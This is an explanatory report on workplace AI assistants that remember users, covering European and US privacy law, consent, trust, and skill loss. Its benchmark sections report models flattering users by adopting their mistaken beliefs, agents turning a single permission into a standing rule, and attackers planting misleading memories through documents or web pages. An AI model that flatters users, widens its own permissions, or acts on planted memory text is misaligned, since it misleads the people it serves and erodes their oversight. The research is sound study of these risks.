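In several European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them to management. The Working Party noted that some countries require the council's approval for a policy on monitoring computer use. It recommended that employers everywhere involve a representative sample of staff, since the IT departments that usually write these policies think mainly about security. In Germany, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

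The Hamburg Labour Court applied the German rule to ChatGPT in January 2024. An employer had let its staff use ChatGPT in a browser with their own private accounts, and the works council asked the court to stop this. The council lost, largely because the employer could not see what people did in those accounts and so could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. The court's reasoning suggests that a works council would have a much stronger case against company accounts whose conversations and memories an administrator can export.

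### European law in December 2026

The GDPR may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which might have taken some records out of the law's reach. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and the institutions must then negotiate, so the rules on consent and access described above still apply.

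Workers have most reason to watch the proposal's changes to access requests. Turki explains that the proposal could let an employer resist a request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. An account manager who asked for her data because she suspected that a note had kept her from being promoted would be making such a request. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and argue that workers would have found them harder to win. The institute serves trade unions, and the study's conclusion is a legal prediction about a text that may still change. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

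The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for evaluating workers or deciding on promotion and dismissal. An amendment that governments adopted on 29 June 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, a trade body's note to its members, confirms that this date covers systems used in employment. An assistant that drafts memos is not high-risk merely because it remembers people. If an employer turned it into a tool for rating staff, the high-risk rules could apply, but not before December 2027.

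### The contrast with the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. An American employer usually doesn't need a legal ground to store notes about its staff, so the validity of a worker's consent seldom comes up. Consent does matter under federal wiretapping law, which permits the interception of messages if one party consents. Courts have often inferred that consent when employees kept using a system after a clear warning. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring and obtain an acknowledgement, but this only confirms that the employee received the notice.

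California comes closest to the European approach. Since January 2023 its consumer privacy law, the CCPA, has fully covered employees of the businesses it applies to, mainly larger companies. Employees can ask what their employer has collected about them, have errors corrected and, with many exceptions, have data deleted. Loomba and Leong add that the law counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. The account manager could therefore have the same rights over the inference "relies on discounts to keep clients" as over anything she typed.

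She would still lack an important protection that workers have in Europe. California gives her rights over the notes once they exist, but generally doesn't require her employer to show beforehand that its need for them outweighs her interests.

### Optional memory and fixed targets

Suppose the account manager's employer lets everyone turn memory off and promises not to penalise anyone who does. It then bases each person's proposal quota on the team average, and nearly everyone else uses memory. In the earlier worked example, memory saved about 42 hours a year, or nearly an hour per working week. If that figure is right and she turns memory off, she must work that extra time each week or fall behind.

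A worker can be worse off for refusing an assistant even if no one has threatened her. The EDPB (2024) considered a similar problem in an opinion on large online platforms that charge people who refuse tracking. It found that people may suffer a detriment if refusing excludes them from a service that is decisive for their social life or professional contacts, especially if they are locked in. The opinion does not deal with employers, but the comparison is fair. A worker can also become locked in, because an assistant with two years of notes on her clients is harder to give up than it was to accept.

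The employer could give people who work without the assistant's memory a shared client file and custom instructions that replace most of what memory does, or adjust their targets to allow for the time they lose. If it does neither, it cannot honestly describe memory as optional.

### A colleague who never used the assistant

Tom, who missed two deadlines in April, has never opened the assistant, so he has no setting to turn off. The account manager cannot consent on his behalf, and relying on consent alone would leave him unprotected.

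Tom's employer therefore needs a ground other than consent for every note about him, and whether a note passes the balancing test again depends on its content. A note that he reviews proposals would pass. "Tom often misses deadlines" has some use in planning, but a project schedule would be more accurate. The Working Party reasoned similarly about cameras in lorry cabs, which may also film pedestrians. It concluded that the company's interest in improving its drivers' skills did not justify collecting data about such third parties.

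The GDPR normally requires an organisation to tell people when it obtains data about them from someone else. An employer could hardly message Tom every time a colleague's assistant noted his name, but it could tell all staff that assistants may keep notes about them and name someone who will find and correct those notes on request. Even then, Tom would have to suspect that a note existed before he asked.

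### From preferences to performance reviews

In this case, the account manager's employer asks whether the assistant may remember her working preferences to help her draft documents, and she really does agree. A year later, the personnel department notices that the assistant's notes also show how often she asks for help with pricing. It first uses the notes to suggest training courses, then adds them to what managers see before a review.

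The EDPB calls this gradual widening of purposes "function creep". In one of its examples, a cable company uses customers' viewing habits, with their consent, to recommend films. The company needs new consent if it later wants to let other firms send advertising based on those habits. The account manager's employer would likewise need either new consent, which regulators would probably not accept for a performance review, or another legal ground that fits the new purpose. In a closer example from the Working Party, an employer may record who enters a server room to protect the data inside, but it can't justify continuous records of staff's exact comings and goings if it also uses them to evaluate performance.

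Suggesting a training course is the difficult step, because it might help her. But her questions are a poor measure of her skill, because someone who asks about pricing may be careful or may handle the hardest clients. Once workers learn that asking for help counts against them, they will also ask less, and the assistant will be less useful for the purpose they agreed to.

Leaving the final decision to a manager may not solve the problem. In one of the Uber cases that Turki describes, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after software had flagged possible fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, partly because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A manager who signs an assessment that an assistant drafted from its notes, without checking those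 notes, would be open to the same criticism. Using a worker's notes to teach the assistant her job raises a separate question of consent, about her expertise more than her privacy.

### Agreeing on limits together

When consent is individual, each worker has to bargain alone, usually about future uses that nobody can foresee. A collective agreement between an employer and a union or works council avoids part of this problem. The representatives can take advice, study the product and refuse without any one employee standing out. Their agreement can also protect people whose consent nobody sought. Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries to set more specific rules on employees' data by law or through collective agreements.

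The most valuable terms for an assistant's memory would limit what the employer may do with it. An agreement could bar managers from using memories in reviews, promotions or discipline, and allow searches only for a recorded reason that a workers' representative can check. It could also set a deadline for deleting old notes and require targets that workers can meet without using the memory feature. These limits would greatly reduce the risk to a worker who overlooks a setting.

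Xu and colleagues offer modest evidence that people like rules set in advance. They built FENCE, a filter that lets users choose which categories of information the assistant may use in the current conversation but not remember. Fifteen people compared it with the usual method of finding and deleting memories afterwards, and described FENCE as easier to use and more trustworthy. The study was small and looked at individual users, not employers' policies, but the researchers conclude more broadly that shared policies should set what AI must not remember, instead of leaving each person to delete memories afterwards.

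Collective agreements have weaknesses too. Many workers have neither a union nor a works council. Representatives might also give up a protection that matters greatly to a few people, such as those with a long illness, in exchange for something the majority wants more. European law sets a minimum standard for these agreements. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a works agreement on staff data must also satisfy the GDPR's general requirements, and that courts may fully review whether it does. The case concerned a German employer that had transferred staff data to the personnel software Workday under such an agreement.

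An agreement also shouldn't replace the individual's choice. A colleague of the account manager may want no memory at all, even under good rules, and can refuse it without depriving the others of anything. Workers' representatives need a log of every search of the memory, including who made it and why, because workers cannot see what managers look up.

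## When trust in a remembering assistant is warranted

Trust in an employer and trust in an assistant's advice rest on different evidence. A rule against searching the assistant's memories for use in performance reviews gives the account manager a reason to trust her employer, but not to believe the assistant when it tells her that her plan for a client is sound.

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the other party deserve that trust. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) summarises as whether the other party can perform, intends well and keeps to acceptable principles. Reliance is what a person does, such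 as sending the assistant's draft to a client without checking it. A worker with a tight quota may rely on an assistant she doesn't trust. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnography of people who use conversational AI in daily life, found that they mostly weighed what it let them do against the consequences of a mistake, rather than deciding whether to trust it.

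Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the trusted party is for the task at hand. John Lee and Katrina See argued for it in a 2004 article on automation, which set appropriate reliance as the goal for designers. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) applies the idea to memory, proposing that users should be able to anticipate when a system will recall something, ask, or withhold private details. If an assistant gets the length of a memo right every time but misses half the flaws in a pricing plan, calibrated trust in it would be high for memo length and low for finding flaws in pricing plans.

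### The assistant, the vendor and the employer

The account manager needs correct answers from the assistant, honest handling of her data from the vendor, and restraint from her employer, which may be able to read the notes. She can reasonably trust one without trusting the others. Even if the assistant formats every memo perfectly, an administrator may export what it remembers about her. The assistant may still address a renewal to Daniel, who no longer signs contracts, even if her employer has signed a strict agreement on searches. She could believe OpenAI's statement that it does not train on data from business workspaces by default and still keep her job search out of a workspace whose owner can export conversations.

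Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees. One wanted an assistant to respond with compassion and knew that this would require personal information, but declined to provide it for lack of "full trust in AI". Microsoft was this person's employer and may also have been the assistant's vendor, so the remark could express doubt about the AI, the vendor or the employer.

Only ability applies straightforwardly to the assistant, because software has no intentions towards the person using it. Benevolence and integrity apply to the companies. The vendor's motives still affect the answers, because a vendor gains when people enjoy using its product, and people tend to enjoy being agreed with. The account manager therefore has more reason to doubt an answer that flatters her than one that tells her where a file is.

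### Being remembered and being right

*Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 169 people, recruited through university noticeboards, talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing their teeth. One version of the chatbot quoted what the person had said the week before, another paraphrased it, and the third mentioned the earlier conversation only in general terms.

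Referring to past conversations can make a chatbot seem more intelligent without making it more capable. In one study, the same scripted software ran three versions of a chatbot. People rated the versions that quoted or paraphrased their earlier words as more intelligent and more engaged, but were no keener to keep using them. Those who saw their own words quoted worried more that the chatbot was collecting too much information about them, though concern was low in every group. The study was not set in a workplace, and the researchers varied how the chatbot referred to the past, not the quality of its advice.

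Newer experiments have compared systems with memory switched on and off. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people rated robots with long-term memory far higher than robots without it on recall and awareness of users' preferences, and moderately higher on how natural the conversation felt. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents over 20 sessions and found that memory shortened conversations and raised satisfaction. Some of the higher ratings were deserved, since the systems with memory did recall more and follow preferences better. Neither study shows that systems with memory give better advice on other matters.

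Satisfaction can also rise for reasons other than memory. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion agent for two weeks. Their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while their opening messages became about 3 per cent shorter each day. Familiarity may explain these changes as well as memory does. In the diary study by Sumida and colleagues, better recall made almost no difference to ratings, so better memory does not always raise satisfaction.

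Memory can make an answer sound better informed than it is, for example by adding the name of an account manager's client and last year's price. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) found that relevant memories generally improved models' answers, but that models often repeated irrelevant ones to no benefit. Adding memories also tended to make models less accurate on general facts about the world, apparently because the extra context encouraged more specific claims.

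### How PersistBench tests the misuse of memory

*PersistBench* measures how often memories affect models' answers when they should not. Each of its 500 invented cases pairs a request with 4 to 16 remembered facts about a fictional user. The researchers placed all the facts in the model's system instructions, and no workers took part.

In 200 cases, the memories come from one area of the user's life, such as schooling, and the request concerns another, such as health. In another 200, the request calls for an objective answer, but the memories record a belief or self-image that favours a particular answer. The last 100 cases test whether a model uses a memory when it should, so that it can't do well by ignoring every memory.

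A second model scored the replies. *Memadapter* (2026), which uses the same test, reproduces part of that model's instructions for judging sycophancy. They allow an assistant to adapt its style, tone or format to the user, but not its facts or moral judgements. By this standard, an assistant can personalise its answer to the account manager by keeping it to one page, but it is sycophantic if it tells her that discounts keep clients loyal just because she has said she thinks so.

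For the two kinds of misuse, the researchers generated three replies to each request and counted a failure if any were bad. For useful memories, they generated one reply and counted a failure if the model missed any relevant memory.

| Model | Irrelevant memory affects the answer (per cent) | Sycophancy (per cent) | Useful memory missed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82 | 55 |
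| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 83.5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 33.5 | 94 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 96 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5 | 96.5 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5 | 97 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 38 | 98.5 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 47 | 99 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5 | 99 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76 | 99.5 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 61.5 | 99.5 | 33 |
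| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5 | 99.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91 | 100 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 86 | 100 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |

The typical model let an irrelevant memory affect its answer in 53 per cent of cases and was sycophantic in 98 per cent. Being good at using memories did not prevent these failures. Gemini 3 Pro missed only 4 per cent of useful memories but failed every sycophancy case.

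These figures greatly overstate how often an office worker would meet the problem. The researchers built the cases with a search that favoured whatever made models fail, then kept those that also made models outside the search fail. They argue that the sycophancy cases still approximate the risk in real use, but this is hard to accept given how the cases were chosen. Counting the worst of three replies raises the rates further. GPT-5.2's 59 per cent could reflect a failure rate as low as 26 per cent for single replies, but for the typical model that rate would be at least about 72 per cent.

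The models were substantially less sycophantic with memory switched off, though some sycophancy remained. When the researchers gave each request a different user's memories, irrelevant details affected answers 2 to 12 times less often. Six people compared replies from eight of the models and ranked them in much the same order as the automatic scoring did.

Models failed an average of 93 per cent of the 81 sycophancy cases about professional life, and 92 per cent of the cases in which a memory recorded that the user was an expert. An assistant that remembers the account manager's ten years in sales might therefore correct her less often on the subjects where she most needs a second opinion.

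When the researchers gave models only the memories that closely resembled the request, average sycophancy fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the share of useful memories the models missed rose from 20 to 97 per cent. A better compromise was to instruct the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

### Whether a longer history brings more agreement

*PersistBench* used invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 American college students, who each sent a study chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and measured how readily the models took the user's side.

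A short memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even after made-up conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so a long conversation seems to encourage agreement in that model whatever it contains.

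Whether trust is warranted also depends on how an assistant condenses conversations. For *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the software company Writer generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. They measured the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without any history but now got wrong in the direction of the user's belief.

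On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's view 1.6 per cent of the time when it had the whole conversation and 40.2 per cent when it had notes from a system called Mem0. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7 and 41.2 per cent. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose only from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent. Whether a pricing plan is wise is a matter of judgement, so the moral results are probably the closer guide, although nobody has tested this.

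Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to what the notes leave out. Mem0 recorded what the user believed and usually dropped the assistant's correction. The model later adopted the user's misconception almost as often when the assistant had argued against it (42 per cent) as when the assistant had supported it (44 per cent). When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the figure fell to 7 per cent. A worker who changes her mind can therefore reduce this risk by saying so in the chat.

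Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides said reduced the switching from 41 to 13 per cent, and the model answered slightly more questions about past conversations correctly. Memory can also improve a model's judgement. When the model had been wrong and the user's stored belief was right, the memory systems led the model to the correct answer on 72 to 87 per cent of moral questions and roughly 40 per cent of scientific ones.

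Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found a larger effect on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 per cent of them correctly without memory, between 56 and 63 per cent with each of seven memory systems, and 62 per cent with the full conversation. In tests of three of the systems with a smaller model, about 61 per cent of errors came after the system had found the right memory, so better search would not have prevented them.

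One of their tasks tests whether a model applies a preference too widely. For instance, a model that remembers a user's preference for concise writing should not cut required detail from a team report. The account manager's rule about one-page memos could cause this mistake.

Asking the model "Are you sure?" reduced its accuracy by an average of 10 to 28 per cent, depending on the memory system, perhaps because the question led it to defend an answer that memory had already shaped. Telling the model to be cautious with memory helped when a memory contradicted the evidence, but weakened answers that should have been personal.

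Most of these models are no longer the latest. *The Memory Trap* (November 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and several Claude models as agents that write their own notes. GPT-5.6 was more sycophantic with notes from earlier, harmless sessions than without them. Better models may have reduced the problem, as GPT 5.1's result suggests, but they have not removed it.

### What the assistant's approval is worth

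Suppose the account manager shows the assistant each plan before she takes it to a client. Half of her plans are sound. The assistant approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, it approves 45 sound and 15 unsound, so a plan it approves has a 75 per cent chance (45 in 60) of being sound.

Now suppose the assistant remembers that she likes bold offers and dislikes being slowed down, and starts approving 60 per cent of the unsound plans. It then approves 45 sound plans and 30 unsound ones, so a plan it approves has only a 60 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 50 per cent before she asked.

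The loss depends on how good her plans are to begin with.

| Plans that are sound before she asks (per cent) | Chance that an approved plan is sound, without remembered preferences (per cent) | Chance with them (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 27 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 80 | 92 | 86 |

An experienced planner loses little, while someone new to the job, who has more bad plans to catch, loses a lot. Objections lose less of their reliability than approval does. In the original example, the assistant objects to 35 unsound plans and 5 sound ones, so an objection is right 88 per cent of the time. When the assistant remembers the planner's preferences, an objection is still right 80 per cent of the time. A planner should therefore take it seriously when an assistant that usually agrees with her raises a problem.

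She would have trouble noticing the change. The assistant now approves 75 plans in 100 instead of 60, which she could easily take as a sign that it understands her business better. That might be true. If memory of the client helped the assistant catch more bad plans, so that it endorsed only 20 per cent of them, an approved plan would have an 82 per cent chance of being good. To find out, she could take old plans whose results she knows, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and compare the assistant's verdicts with memory on and off.

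### What workers ask of an assistant

In July and August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees about 75 qualities of a great co-worker. One group of 732 rated how important each quality was in a human colleague, and a separate group of 802 rated how important it was in an AI, both on a five-step scale from detrimental to essential.

The researchers grouped the qualities. The group that includes a shared understanding of the work averaged 4.23 for people and 4.43 for AI. Respondents who explained such ratings for AI often mentioned not having to repeat the same context. Another group averaged 3.98 for people and 4.35 for AI. It includes resistance to flattery, which the survey described as "does not just tell you what you want to hear", along with availability, knowledge of the field and knowing whom to ask. The average is therefore only a rough guide to how people feel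 about flattery, but respondents wanted each of these four qualities more strongly from an AI than from a colleague.

Workers thus want an assistant that remembers their situation but will still disagree with them. One wrote, "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" The memory tests suggest that today's systems remember a user's situation more dependably than they disagree with the user.

The survey measured what people said they valued, not what they did, and people who say they want criticism may still prefer an assistant that praises them. It also did not compare assistants with and without memory. All the respondents worked for one company that sells AI, and only about one in ten invited employees responded.

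### False and planted memories

An assistant can hold a false memory without anyone intending it. Dash and colleagues found weak or no support for about one in eleven of the ChatGPT memories they checked. An assistant can also turn a single event into a rule. If a user lets an agent send one email without showing it to her first, the agent might record that she never needs to approve emails. *The Memory Trap* found that between 69 and 94 per cent of the Claude models' notes about permissions were written as standing rules, compared with 15 per cent of GPT-5.6's.

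Attackers plant other false memories deliberately. Microsoft's security post *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) explains why memory makes an assistant easier to manipulate. An attacker no longer has to succeed within one conversation, but can get the assistant to store something misleading that takes effect days later in an unrelated one, when the user is less alert and investigators have more trouble finding the cause. The misleading text may come from a document or web page that the worker opened for ordinary reasons.

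Companies have already tried to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all meant to make assistants remember a firm as trustworthy or recommend it first. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts worked. If one did, the account manager might ask for a conference venue months later and receive a planted recommendation that looked like personal advice.

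Trusting the assistant's reasoning only as much as it deserves would not protect her here, because good reasoning from a planted note still leads to the wrong venue. Much of the defence has to come from the vendor. Microsoft says Copilot screens content for malicious instructions before storing it and checks that each explicit request to save a memory matches what the user wanted, but it gives no figures for how many attacks get through. Microsoft also says Copilot now records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, whereas its May documentation said Purview did not log memory actions.

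### Whether seeing the memories helps

Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* advises developers to treat a memory as "candidate context, not authoritative truth". It also tells them to notify users when the system creates a memory and to show how a memory influenced an answer. *Forgetful but Faithful* proposes that each memory carry a record of how it entered the system. These proposals are sensible, but showing users this information can reveal only some errors.

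| Problem | What the worker learns from seeing the memory | What a link to its source adds |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong guess about her | That the guess is wrong, if she reads it | Whether she ever said it |
| An outdated fact | That it is out of date, if she remembers the change | The date of the original |
| A planted memory | That she doesn't recognise the note | That it came from a document or website, not from her |
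| A true preference that sways a verdict | Nothing, because the note is accurate | Nothing |
| A memory missing from the display | Nothing | Nothing |

Source links are therefore most useful against planted memories and least useful against sycophancy. The account manager likes bold offers, so a link to the chat where she said so would only confirm that the memory is accurate.

People also have to look, and the people Zhang and colleagues studied rarely did unless the software prompted them. More information can also increase misplaced trust. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. A list of sources under an answer might have the same effect on someone who doesn't open them. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues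 in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when they had to think about a problem before seeing its answer, but they liked the system less.

Researchers also do not know how these habits develop over months of use. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of assistants that people talk to, lists questions that remain untested, including whether a corrected preference stays corrected in later sessions and how repeated success changes what people delegate. Until such studies exist, a worker can match her checking to the kind of help she wants. She will see at once if a memo is the wrong length, but she needs to check a remembered price or name against the contract. If she wants a judgement of her own plan, she can write down her doubts first, then describe the plan as a colleague's in a temporary chat that uses no memory. If the answer is much less favourable than the one she gets in her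 usual chat, she should ask again a few times in both, since a model's answers vary between attempts. If the gap persists, what the assistant remembers about her is probably affecting its judgement.

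## Dependence and its effect on skill

A worker can trust her assistant exactly as much as it deserves and still be unable to do her job without it. Even if it never gives her a bad answer, she will struggle when the service goes down, her employer switches products, or she moves to a job where she can't take its memory with her.

### The removal test

A worker is dependent on an assistant if losing it or its memory would leave her markedly less able to do her job. The simplest way to check for dependence is to ask what she could still do if either disappeared tomorrow.

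The account manager may depend on the whole assistant without depending on its memory. If she lost only the memory, she would have to tell the assistant who the client is, what they agreed in April and why another discount would be a mistake. If she can do that from her own knowledge or from the client's file, she doesn't depend on the memory. If she lost the whole assistant, she would also have to plan the renewal and write the offer herself.

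Workers depend on an assistant when they cannot do their work without it. Frequent use does not show dependence, since someone may ask for help with every email and still be able to write good ones alone. An assistant's memory may also be merely convenient. A worker who would lose an hour a week without it would be slower but could still do everything. The line is not sharp, because a worker whose targets leave no spare time may be unable to meet them if she works even a little slower.

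Overreliance is different from dependence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI's incorrect recommendations. The account manager overrelies on her assistant if she sends a renewal to Daniel, who no longer signs contracts, because the assistant put his name on it. She could do that in her first week, before she has come to depend on the assistant, and she could also come to depend on one that never makes such a mistake.

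The removal test can show that a worker can't do a task without the assistant, but not why. She may have lost an ability she once had, which is deskilling. She may never have learned it. Or she may have the skill but lack the information, because only the assistant stored the client's history. More practice would help in the first case, training in the second and a backup of the records in the third.

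To show deskilling, researchers need to measure what people can do without AI both before and after they start using it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that the usage data AI companies collect contain neither measurement. The data record which tasks people bring to an assistant and what they get back, and they come mostly from people who already have the skills in question.

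*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a removal test. Ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, went without the tools for four working days and kept a diary. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, and some lowered their standards. One stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to a professor. Others found web searches surprisingly laborious. One participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if one had been due that week.

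The researchers interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skill. That interpretation is fair for the slow searches, since someone out of practice with search engines may recover within days, but it is less convincing for the student who had never coded alone. The study had no comparison group and removed the whole assistant, so it can't show the effect of losing only its memory.

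### Remembering who knows

People handed mental work to tools long before AI. In 2016 the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less thought. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) quote this definition in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* and give a calendar reminder as an example. They also describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each. People who offloaded more did better at the immediate task but worse on an unexpected memory test. When people knew the test was coming, offloading did them almost no harm.

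A person can also offload facts onto other people. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for the way couples and groups divide up what they remember. Each member knows some things and knows who holds the rest. An account manager, for example, doesn't need to learn the travel policy if she knows that a colleague has. In a 2011 paper in *Science*, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner extended the idea to computers. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises their finding as showing that when people expect to be able to look something up later, they may remember where to find it better than the information itself. It is unclear how far this amounts to a lasting loss of memory, and Lee and colleagues describe the evidence for "digital amnesia" as largely inconclusive.

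An assistant's memory fits transactive memory imperfectly. To use what a colleague knows, an account manager has to remember that he knows it and ask him. An assistant often supplies its notes without being asked, so she can benefit from a fact without remembering that it exists. For example, an assistant might have stored a client's objection to automatic renewal two years ago and left that clause out of every draft since without telling her. If that memory were lost, she would no longer have the fact or any reason to look for it.

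### The argument that memory deepens dependence

Any capable assistant allows people to offload work. The argument that memory makes them more dependent has four premises:

1. Memory removes the need to state one's goals and background.
2. Stating them is part of practising the skill.
3. Skills that people stop practising weaken.
4. The loss appears when the assistant fails or is absent.

The first premise is more accurate for background than for goals. If an assistant remembers a client, the account manager may not have to write a paragraph of history, but she still has to say whether she wants to keep the client, raise the price or end the contract. Standing goals are an exception. If the assistant has stored "will accept almost any terms to keep this client", it may keep planning for that even when she would have changed her mind if asked.

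#### Whether stating the problem is practice

The second premise matters most, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment on learning to program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional software developers, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

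Participants' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may have done better because they were more curious.

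Some participants spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording what they wanted to ask. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this effort may have helped them learn, and that tools which don't require people to compose questions may do more harm to learning. If they are right, an assistant whose memory lets people write shorter questions could also do more harm to learning. But the experiment varied access to AI, not memory, and it didn't separately test whether composing questions helps people learn.

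The survey by Lee and colleagues gives the premise less support. They asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks, and collected 936 examples. When participants explained how they had thought critically, 125 described checking the output against objective criteria, 30 mentioned writing or revising the prompt and only six mentioned working out their goal. But people may overlook the thinking they do before they start typing. One teacher discovered what she wanted by trying to describe it. She asked for a picture about hand washing, saw that it lacked soap dispensers and changed her prompt.

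The second premise is plausible when the background a worker no longer has to explain contains a judgement, but weak when it contains only facts and preferences. She learns nothing from typing "I work in sales and prefer one page" for the hundredth time. But she has to understand a client to explain that it complains about the price when it is really worried about its own budget approval. If the assistant stored that explanation in March and reuses it in September, she may never ask whether it still holds.

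#### Skills that experienced people stop using

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI for one visible part of an examination and researchers can count what the doctors find without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to highlight polyps, growths in the bowel, at the end of 2021. The doctors then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it.

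The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Inexperience can't explain the fall, because all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Differences between the patients in the two periods might explain it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not randomise the order of the periods, so other differences could remain.

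A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI (per cent) | With AI (per cent) | After AI (per cent) |
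|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors found more while the software was on, but kept no measurable benefit after it was removed. Several of them performed few examinations in the last period.

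The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate loss of skill, smaller than the Polish figure suggests, would be consistent with both. Among experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the odds before, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the ratio was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. Neither study involved an assistant that remembered anything about the doctor, and spotting a polyp takes sustained visual attention, which has little in common with planning a contract renewal.

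Evidence from older technologies is also mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts satellite navigation with calculators. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. But two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Teachers could make sure those pupils still practised, whereas nobody makes drivers practise finding their way.

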